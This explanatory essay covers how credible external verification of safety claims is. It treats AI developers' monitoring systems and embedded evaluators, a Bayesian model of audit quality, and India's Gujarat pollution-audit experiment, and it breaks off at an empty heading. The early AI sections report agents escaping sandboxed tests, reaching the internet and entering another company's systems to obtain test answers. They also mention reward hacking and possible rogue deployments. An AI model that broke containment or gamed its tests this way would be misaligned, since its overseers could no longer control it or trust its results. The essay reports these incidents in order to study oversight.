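# What makes external verification of safety and conduct claims credible

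## What external verification is and who takes part

External verification means that someone outside an organisation checks its claims about its own safety or conduct. Accountants check the books of listed companies, labour inspectors visit factories, and the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Their reports serve people who have to act on a claim but cannot examine the evidence themselves. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to accept such checks too, though most of the rules for them have not yet been written.

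OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, made a claim of this kind at the end of October 2026 about the system it uses to monitor its own AI models for worrying behaviour. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company said the system now covered all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, as well as every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (a form of training) that involved models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Nobody is better placed than OpenAI to know whether that is true, because it holds the logs and the source code and employs the engineers who built the system. This raises the question of what an outsider's word could add.

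Two outside groups had already examined an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system and found gaps. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, reports that METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, each sent a researcher into OpenAI between July 21 and August 11. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* gives their estimate that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The two groups assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was extending it while they worked, so the estimate does not contradict the October claim. But it does not cover the new system either, so readers of the October announcement had to take the company's word for that.

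*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, gives two reasons why a developer's checks on itself fall short. First, its staff may not foresee how a system will do harm, and a close-knit team easily talks itself out of its doubts. Second, the developer wants to release the product, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Both problems can arise without anyone lying. Similarly, a report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, concedes that in his own company's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

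Careful companies have their own reason to want outside checks. Precautions cost money, but a careless competitor can make the same safety claims without spending anything. Customers who cannot tell the two companies apart have no reason to pay more for the careful one. Brundage and colleagues describe this as adverse selection, in which sellers who invest in quality lose out because buyers cannot observe it. A check that customers believe would let the careful company prove that it is more careful than its competitor.

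### The parties to a check

The verified party is the company, state or other body whose claim is being checked. The verifier is the outside person or organisation that checks it, and the relying party is whoever acts on the result, such as a regulator, an investor, a customer, another state or the public. In the summer review, OpenAI was the verified party, METR and Redwood were the verifiers, and anyone who drew conclusions from their published summary was a relying party. One body can fill two roles, as when a regulator sends its own inspectors and relies on their findings. More often, the relying party has not hired the verifier or watched it work, and cannot dismiss it, which leads to many of the problems in verification.

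Practitioners also sort checks by the checker's relation to the organisation. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself, as OpenAI does when it tests its own monitors. A second-party check comes from someone with a direct interest in the organisation's performance, such as a clothing brand that inspects its supplier's sewing floor. A third-party check comes from someone who is neither the organisation nor its customer. These labels describe only the checker's formal position, so a consultancy that the supplier picked and paid still counts as a third party, even if it hopes to be hired again.

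### Kinds of verification

People use "audit", "inspection" and "evaluation" loosely, sometimes for the same piece of work. The three differ in what the verifier examines and what it delivers.

| Kind | What the verifier examines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Records, systems and practices over a period, compared with a claim or standard | A reasoned opinion on whether the claim holds or the organisation meets the standard |
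| Inspection | A site, object or process as it is on the day | Findings, often with a list of defects to correct |
| Certification | A product or management system, compared with a published standard | A certificate or mark, usually for a limited term |
| Evaluation | How something performs or behaves under test | Measurements and an interpretation, with or without a pass mark |
| Long-term monitoring | Activity as it happens, through instruments, data feeds or resident staff | A running record, and alerts when something changes |

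In AI, "evaluation" usually means testing a model by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, either to find out what it can do (write working attack code, for instance) or to catch it misbehaving. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of models and the organisations that run them, and reserve "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. A frontier AI audit, as they use the term, involves both evaluation and verification and relies on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

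The distinction matters because a test may establish that a model failed to build a weapon under laboratory conditions without showing whether the company keeps its promises about who may use that model, while an auditor may find every procedure in order and learn little about what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, changed during the three weeks when METR and Redwood were studying it.

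Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance from limited assurance. In reasonable assurance, the verifier gathers enough evidence to state with high confidence, though not certainty, that a claim is correct in all important respects. In limited assurance, the verifier does less work and states only that it found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The paper places the best current practice at AAL-1 and considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

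### Four conditions

The credibility of an external check depends largely on four conditions. Independence means the verifier can choose what to examine, reach an adverse finding and report it without loss to itself. Funding matters because a verifier that needs money from the party it is checking has a reason to be lenient. Access is what the verifier may see, test, visit and ask, for how long, and with how much notice. Public reporting means that those who rely on the check can read what the verifier found and what it could not examine.

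These conditions can conflict. A company's own staff have all the access they need but little credibility with outsiders, while people with no ties to the company often see too little to judge the risk. A verifier who needs the company's permission for access may hesitate to offend it. AI evaluators told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, that they have to be careful because they want the companies "to let us back in", as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

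### Terms from AI development

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models, which Brundage and colleagues define as those performing no more than a year behind the state of the art. Training can take months, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. An evaluator who can compare checkpoints may be able to work out when an unwanted behavior appeared, which is hard to do from the finished model alone.

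Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for attempts that score well. One continuous stretch of this training is called a run. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to score well without doing the task, so an outsider who wants to know why a model cheats has good reason to ask about its runs. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Monitors can search it for signs of bad intent, although it does not always accurately show how the model reached its answer.

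Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release. Outsiders who can test only the public product learn little about it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It focused particularly on agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run in ways their developers did not intend, but could not have made those deployments very robust.

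A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power. It suits outside checking because the developer has to commit to particular steps, which a verifier can challenge one at a time.

### Who evaluates AI developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the most prominent nonprofit evaluator. Beth Barnes, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* It tests how well AI agents can do tasks such as software development and hacking without human help. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of developers' models, as it discloses on its site in *Featured Research*. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against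 their developers' intentions. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies how AI systems behave, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge and abilities in biology. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government evaluators. Brundage and colleagues credit these two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release, which is some of the better evidence that outside testing leads to changes.

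Commercial firms have joined them. CNBC (2026) reported that Vals AI, a start-up that tests how models perform on industry tasks, had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 within the year, and that Anthropic had engaged Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The field is still tiny compared with the companies it examines. METR employs fewer than 50 people full time, though its funding is growing fast. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for licensed AI verifiers, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

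### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an internal test of hacking ability. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted itself to reach the internet, and moved through the company's research environment. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed solutions to the test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes a similar disclosure by Anthropic, whose Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the real systems of outside organisations. METR documented the OpenAI case together with Redwood Research, and later began to investigate Anthropic's. In September another OpenAI model reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had designed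 to be isolated, and the company paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days.

The July and September failures happened while the developers were training or testing models. Tests of a released product would not have caught them in time, so attention moved to what outsiders could see inside the companies.

On September 12, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, verify that it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place alongside bank employees, and committed Anthropic to providing this access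 whatever its competitors did. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers, direct access to staff, and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from a report, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

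Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that his company would also give evaluators employee-level access, Outlook India reported in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Both pledges were companies' claims about their own future conduct. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, but the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the terms weaker than what Altman promised.

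The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. President Trump unveiled the one-page document, and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as people intend) and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It is also to engage "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls, and appoint an independent board committee to receive reports from both the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator.

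Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". By contrast, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028, as MINT Research notes in *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and CNBC found in October that questions about funding, access and reporting were still unanswered. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, so the companies being audited will help write the standards used to judge them.

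## How much a favourable report should change belief

If an auditor engaged under the White House accord reports that a company's safety controls work, how much that should reassure readers depends on what the auditor would have reported if the controls had been failing. The favourable report is good evidence if the auditor would probably have found the failure and made it known, but it is no evidence if the report would have been favourable either way.

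In 1981, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the "market-assessed joint probability" that an auditor will discover a breach in a client's accounting system and also report it. "Joint" means that both have to happen. "Market-assessed" means that outsiders estimate the probability, because they cannot watch the auditor at work.

Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited. The other is from *A review of archival auditing research*, where DeFond and Zhang (2014) equate higher audit quality with "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". Quality in this sense depends on the audited firm as well as the auditor, since a firm with good accounting systems will tend to have sound accounts whoever audits it. DeAngelo's definition is more useful for judging what the audit itself adds, because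 it concerns what happens when something is wrong.

An auditor can be right without doing any work. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, discuss an imaginary auditor who signs a favourable opinion after little or no examination. The opinion is usually correct, because serious misstatements are rare in public companies' accounts. If one company in 50 had misstated its accounts, an auditor who signed for all of them would be right 98 per cent of the time, but the signature would carry no information. Doxey and colleagues, who prefer to define audit quality by accuracy, answer that the worry is about how reliable such an auditor would be over time. But a reader with a single report needs to know what the auditor would have done if that company's accounts had been misstated.

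### From discovery to the reader

DeAngelo's definition ends when the auditor reports. To cover verification in general, it needs a further step, because an evaluator may report to the company, which then decides what to make public. This gives three probabilities, each conditional on the previous step.

| Factor | Probability that | What mainly acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| d | the verifier discovers a breach, if there is one | Access, skill, time, and freedom to choose what to examine |
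| r | the verifier reports the breach, once it has discovered it | Independence and funding |
| p | the finding reaches the relying party, once the verifier has reported it | Public reporting, including limits on redaction |

The probability that a breach comes to the relying party's attention is the product, drp. *External Audit Quality*, a literature review, likewise links discovery to competence and reporting to independence. In practice the conditions overlap. For example, funding affects both d and r, because money pays for the hours an investigation needs. DeAngelo argued that large audit firms are more trustworthy because they have more clients to lose if exposed. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, found the argument vague on why having more to lose should make a firm better at discovering breaches rather than more willing to report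 them.

Sampling is a simple example of how resources set d. *Comprehension audits* are a proposed check on whether a company's researchers still understand work that AI systems have done for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates how many randomly chosen pieces of work auditors must examine to have a given chance of finding at least one failure. If a fraction x of the work would fail, and failures are independent, the probability that n audits all miss is (1 − x)ⁿ. An 80 per cent chance of finding a failure takes 32 audits if one piece in 20 would fail, and 161 if one in 100 would. A company that permits only ten audits a year therefore limits d, however good its auditors are.

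### Working out the probability

Let b be the probability that a reader gives to a breach before seeing the report. Suppose for now that the verifier never raises a false alarm, so a sound company always receives a clean report, meaning one that discloses no breach. A company with a breach appears clean only if discovery, reporting or publication fails, which has probability 1 − drp. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

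P(breach given a clean report) = b(1 − drp) / (b(1 − drp) + (1 − b))

The numerator is the probability of a breach that stays hidden. The denominator is the probability of a clean report for any reason.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 1,000 safety claims are false, so b = 0.20. A verifier with d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, whose findings always reach the public (p = 1), exposes 144 of the 200 and misses or suppresses the other 56. Readers see 856 clean reports, 800 of them deserved, so the probability that a clean report hides a breach is 56/856, or 6.5 per cent. A clean report therefore cuts the reader's estimate by about two thirds, a substantial reduction, but roughly one in 15 clean reports still covers a false claim.

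Simunic and Stein derived the same formula for financial audits, combining discovery and reporting into the "power" of the auditor's tests. They left out false alarms, reasoning that an auditor who sees signs of a serious error will keep sampling and eventually learn whether it is real.

A clean report multiplies the odds of a breach by 1 − drp, whatever the odds were before, and here that multiplier is 0.28. A reader who started at 50 per cent would end at 21.9 per cent, still slightly higher than the first reader's estimate before seeing any report. The two readers can therefore both accept the audit as sound and still disagree about the company.

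### One weak factor

Now suppose the same verifier depends on the company for future work and reports only one in five of the breaches it discovers. Its skill and access are unchanged, but r falls to 0.2. It exposes 32 of the 200 breaches instead of 144, and the probability of a breach after a clean report rises to 17.4 per cent, close to the reader's initial 20 per cent. A verifier that reliably reports what it finds but has poor access does about as badly.

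| Illustrative case (b = 0.20) | d | r | p | drp | Breach, given a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors strong | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| Verifier seldom reports what it finds | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 | 17.4% |
| Verifier seldom discovers a breach | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 | 17.0% |
| Findings seldom reach the public | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.144 | 17.6% |
| Perfect discovery, weak reporting | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 16.7% |

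Because the factors multiply, the product can never exceed the smallest of them, so one weak factor keeps it low even when the others are strong. Giving the timid verifier complete access, as in the last row, lowers the result by less than one percentage point, while raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 with access unchanged would lower it to 13.0 per cent. A company that offers outsiders generous access but keeps control of what they publish may be spending its effort in the wrong place.

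Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a similar multiplication for audits of AI agents. For a fault that the audited agent has missed, they multiply the chance that an auditor catches it by the chance that the auditor then reports it. The result is zero if the fault leaves no trace in the available records. In one of their cases, an internal audit team checks its company's agent with a second agent from the same model family. The two agents tend to miss the same things, so the second catches only 9.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. The team reports 60 per cent of what it catches, or 5.9 per cent of those visible faults. A clean report from this team would lower a reader's estimate of the chance of such a fault only from 20 per cent to 19.0 per cent.

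In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, replacing the internal team with an outside firm that uses the same model family raises the figure only to 8.9 per cent for most kinds of fault. An internal team with an unrelated model and tamper-proof records does much better, at 51.6 per cent or more for every kind. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs to explore their model rather than measuring them, so other values could change the ranking of internal over external teams. They also found that averaging an audit's grades for independence, technology and evidence overstated its worst-case performance in 92.2 per cent of the combinations they tried. That is largely because their model multiplies its factors together, but it is still a reason to be cautious about scoring an audit by adding up points on a checklist.

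The evidence on whether real audits behave this way is mixed, and the two studies discussed here concern internal auditors, who work for the company they examine, rather than outside verifiers. In *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016), Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues surveyed 189 chief internal auditors at large American companies and measured competence (the ability to prevent or detect misstatements) separately from independence (the inclination to report them). Internal audit was effective in monitoring financial reporting only where both were present. NEOMA Business School's *What's the secret to a high-quality internal audit?* describes research that found no such synergy. Companies improved their internal audits by investing in governance, staff or communication, but combining all three brought no extra gain. The study by Abbott and colleagues is closer to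 the model because its two measures correspond to d and r, whereas good communication with management could help an audit in many ways.

### Verifier shopping

A company can also obtain a clean report by hiring several verifiers and publishing only a favourable result. Suppose it hires three, each with a 0.72 probability of exposing a breach if there is one. If there is a breach and the verifiers succeed or fail independently, all three will expose it with probability 0.72³, or 0.373. In the remaining 62.7 per cent of cases, the company will have at least one clean report to show.

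Of the 1,000 claims, all 800 true ones and about 125 of the false ones now come with a clean report. The probability of a breach given a clean report is therefore 13.5 per cent, twice what it was with a single verifier, even though none of the three verifiers has been lazy or dishonest. A reader who knows the chosen verifier's record and nothing about the other two will still put the figure at 6.5 per cent. With five verifiers to choose from, the true figure would be 16.8 per cent.

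The result is the same if the company hires verifiers one at a time and stops at the first clean report. A sound company would stop after one, because there are no false alarms in this version of the model. Readers who knew how many verifiers a company had engaged could therefore learn a lot from that number alone, and requiring companies to disclose every engagement would remove most of the benefit of shopping. If all three verifiers published clean reports, the probability of a breach would drop to 0.5 per cent.

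That last figure relies heavily on the verifiers' errors being statistically independent. Verifiers who use the same methods or tools will often miss the same breach. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which nine AI judges, drawn from seven model families, carried about as much information as two independent ones. If half of each verifier's 28 per cent chance of missing a breach came from a cause that affected all three at once, three published clean reports would leave the probability of a breach at 3.5 per cent instead of 0.5. Shopping would also work less well, because a company that failed with one verifier would more often fail with the others, and the single displayed report would leave the probability of a breach at 11.0 per cent instead of 13.5.

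### False alarms

Verifiers sometimes report a breach where there is none. An evaluator may misread a log, or test a model in a setting that never occurs in use. If f is the probability of a false alarm about a sound company, the (1 − b) in the denominator of the formula becomes (1 − b)(1 − f). With f = 0.1 and the strong verifier from before, the probability of a breach after a clean report rises from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent, because some sound companies no longer receive clean reports.

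False alarms weaken adverse reports much more than favourable ones. Without false alarms, an adverse report proves a breach. With a false-alarm rate of f = 0.1, the probability of a breach after an adverse report is only 64 per cent, because 144 of the 200 false claims and 80 of the 800 true ones receive adverse reports. A company that hires a second verifier after an adverse report may therefore have an innocent reason.

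A verifier can also reach a 100 per cent detection rate by flagging everything, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to give the false-alarm rate beside the detection rate wherever someone has measured the auditor's performance. If a verifier were as likely to accuse a sound company as one with a breach, its reports, good or bad, would be no evidence of whether a company had a breach.

### Limits of the model

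A single value of r can hide the cases that matter most, because a verifier that depends on the company's goodwill has most reason to keep quiet about the findings that would hurt the company most. Suppose that half of all breaches are minor and half are grave. The verifier discovers 90 per cent of the minor ones and reports them all, but it discovers 70 per cent of the grave ones and reports only one in ten of those it discovers. After a clean report, the overall probability of a breach falls from 20 to 11.4 per cent, but only because minor breaches have become less likely. The probability of a grave breach rises slightly, from 10 to 10.3 per cent, so the clean report gives readers no reassurance about the breaches they probably care about most.

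The prior b also depends on whether managers expect an audit. Those who expect a competent auditor have less reason to misbehave, as Simunic and Stein note, so verification can make a breach less likely before anyone examines the records. The formula leaves out this benefit. The prior also depends on whether the check is voluntary, because companies with something to hide may decline it.

Readers have to estimate d, r and p, and they can get them wrong. In an example from Simunic and Stein, a reader starts by putting the risk of a serious error at 50 per cent and trusts a well-known auditor to catch 99 per cent of such errors. After a clean report, the reader puts the risk at about 1 per cent. But the auditor has cut corners and would catch only 90 per cent, so the risk is actually about 9 per cent. Doxey and colleagues distinguish independence in fact, which makes an audit more accurate,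 from independence in appearance, which gives users confidence in it. In the model, independence in fact changes r, while independence in appearance changes readers' estimate of r. *Bayesian and Belief-Functions Formulas for Auditor Independence Risk Assessment* (Srivastava, Mock and Turner, 2009) offers formulas for assessing the risk that an auditor is not independent, but anyone using them still has to find the inputs.

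Those inputs are hard to obtain even in financial auditing. Researchers often count restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Doxey and colleagues report that serious restatements in the United States have been relatively rare since 2007, compared with a common rule of thumb that accepts a 5 per cent risk of a wrong opinion, and conclude that audit opinions are highly accurate. But a restatement happens only if someone finds the error, and estimates of how many errors go undetected vary widely. Doxey and colleagues cite Dyck, Morse and Zingales, who suggest that 41 per cent of firms were materially misstating their accounts before the American reforms of 2002, and Zakolyukina, whose model implies that between 2 and 22 per cent of chief executives misstate earnings in a given year.

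Doxey and colleagues doubt the higher estimates, with some evidence. Between 2004 and 2021 the American audit regulator found 4,412 deficient audits but uncovered only 233 restatements. *What exactly do we mean by audit quality?* (2023) uses lawsuits and enforcement actions to estimate that failures for which the auditor was clearly to blame occur in under 1 per cent of audits. But we would expect a low rate of known errors from good auditors and also from mediocre auditors with mostly honest clients. Without a separate estimate of b, we cannot tell from the count of failures how much the audits contributed.

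No measured values of d, r or p appear to exist for AI audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in AI systems and measuring how well different audit arrangements expose them, which would give estimates of d. Measuring r would be harder, because a verifier that knows it is in an experiment has no client to lose. Partial evidence on discovery already exists, because an outsider who relied only on the OpenAI monitors that METR and Redwood reviewed could not have found an incident in traffic that those monitors did not cover.

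All three factors apply only to what the verifier set out to check. If half of the 20 per cent risk concerns systems outside the scope, even the strong verifier's clean report leaves a 13.8 per cent chance of a breach somewhere in the company. Readers can easily miss this limit when an audit's title is broader than its contents. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, describes an audit presented as covering whole systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, that measured only the underlying models' performance. An audit can even meet its official standard and still lend credibility to a defective system, which *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) discusses as "audit washing".

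## Who chooses and pays the verifier

A verifier that finds a breach still has to report it, and in most fields the company with the breach chose the verifier and pays its fee. This client-pays model is normal in company accounting, credit rating, food safety certification and carbon offset verification. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported the main field experiment on an alternative in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They wrote then that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

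### How the client's money bends a report

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor faces pressure to report favorably even before starting work. The company can find out which auditors are strict, and the auditors know this. The company can also agree a fee that assumes a particular result, or withhold part of the fee until it has read the report. The auditor will want the contract again the following year, and the company can hire someone else if the last report was damaging. Even if nobody offers a bribe, an auditor who never softens a finding may end up with fewer clients.

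Price competition makes this worse. If both sides already know the report's conclusion, taking measurements wastes money, and an auditor who skips them can charge less than one who takes them.

An earlier draft of the study, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describes the market with a small model. A polluting plant has three options. It can clean up at a cost c, accept an honest report and pay a fine f, or buy a false report. Compared with an honest report, the false one costs the plant an extra

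qV − ΔV

where V is the value of the future business that a lenient auditor can expect, q is the probability that the regulator learns the truth and bars the auditor, and ΔV is the part of V that comes from being known as lenient. The plant picks the cheapest of the three.

Suppose V is 100,000 rupees and ΔV is 10,000. If the regulator catches one false report in 50 (q = 2 per cent), the extra price is 2,000 − 10,000, or minus 8,000 rupees. The auditor would charge less for a false report than for an honest one, because false reports attract customers. The extra price becomes positive only when q exceeds 10 per cent. At 20 per cent it is 10,000 rupees, and a plant will clean up if doing so costs less than both that amount and the fine. A regulator can therefore make false reports more expensive by catching more of them, which raises q, or by taking the choice of auditor away from the plant,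 so that a reputation for leniency no longer brings in work.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Its High Court ordered the scheme because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. In the part of the scheme that researchers studied, each plant hired a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the formal rules were strict. Auditors needed scientific degrees, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off a firm that filed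 inaccurate reports.

A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but plants that hired their own auditors reported paying 24,000 on average. Some people in the trade said that a report could be had for 10,000 to 15,000. In their report to the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues note that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

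The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers selected 233 of the plants at random, assigned each an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings by visiting unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy in the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The other 240 plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors.

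Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the ordinary audits, without warning the auditors that this might happen. Duflo and colleagues could then compare what auditors reported under each system with a second measurement of the same plants.

Ordinary auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. If this cluster had come from plants doing just enough to comply, the back-checks would have shown it too. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up figures that just passed. The back-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, possibly because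 writing down a passing figure cost less than taking a measurement.

Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread) below the back-checks, and 29 per cent of their readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent and the average gap by about 70 per cent.

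These results also allow a rough calculation of how much someone could learn from a favourable reading under each system. The figures below come from the study's estimates for the final season, and the last two rows assume that auditors never reported a violation where the back-check found none.

| All pollutants, final season | Plant hires and pays | Lottery, pool, back-checks and bonus |
|---|---|---|
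| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a passing reading hid a violation | 34% | 8% |

A passing reading reduced the chance of a violation only from 44 to 34 per cent under the old system, but from 38.5 to 8 per cent under the new one. These figures assume that auditors raised no false alarms. If they did raise some, they also missed more real violations, so the figures somewhat overstate their accuracy. The improvement came from both better discovery of violations and more honest reporting, since many auditors had apparently not been taking all the measurements under the old system.

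Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned by lottery than at a plant that had hired it. The poor reports therefore came largely from the terms on which auditors worked, and replacing the auditors while keeping those terms would have achieved little.

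Plants with reformed audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants and from water pollution, while the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the Board usually reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so that a plant slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the average effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

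In a second experiment, the researchers more than doubled government inspections at a random half of a larger group of plants, from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. In preliminary results from Duflo and colleagues, the Board cited these plants for more violations but did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties. Pollution did not fall significantly, and the estimated reduction was about half that from the audit reform. The estimates are too imprecise to prove that better audits work better than extra inspections, but they suggest that more frequent checks achieve little when serious penalties seldom follow.

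### Which part did the work

The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues say their sample was too small to test each change separately, and argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher fees without back-checks would leave room for secret payments. Back-checks would be a weak incentive if plants still chose their auditors, because lenient auditors would win more business. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

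There is some evidence on individual parts of the reform. Average pollution reported in the reformed audits fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but another change for those auditors at the same time could have had the same effect. Auditors at ordinary plants also reported more accurately after a recent back-check, which the researchers treat as tentative evidence that back-checks matter. Extra income alone does not explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money when auditing all of their plants but changed their reports only at some.

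The experiment provides no evidence for adopting pooled funding alone. Every plant with central payment also had random assignment and back-checks, and the researchers raised the pool's money, with no contributions from industry.

*The plumbing of third party audits (2017)*, a blog post about Indian public administration, argues that the design is too demanding for the agencies that most need it. Committed research staff supervised the back-checks, and the post questions whether a weak pollution board could keep up two layers of auditing. It says a test of a single layer would have been preferable. The cost was modest. Duflo and colleagues estimated that proper audits would cost about $400 more per plant per year and back-checks another $180, and pointed out that the Board could run the lottery in a spreadsheet. But the post's main objection is about motivation. It suggests that the Board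 had tolerated worthless reports because they satisfied the court, because doing the audits itself would have been expensive and troublesome, and because powerful industries liked things as they were.

### What Gujarat did afterwards

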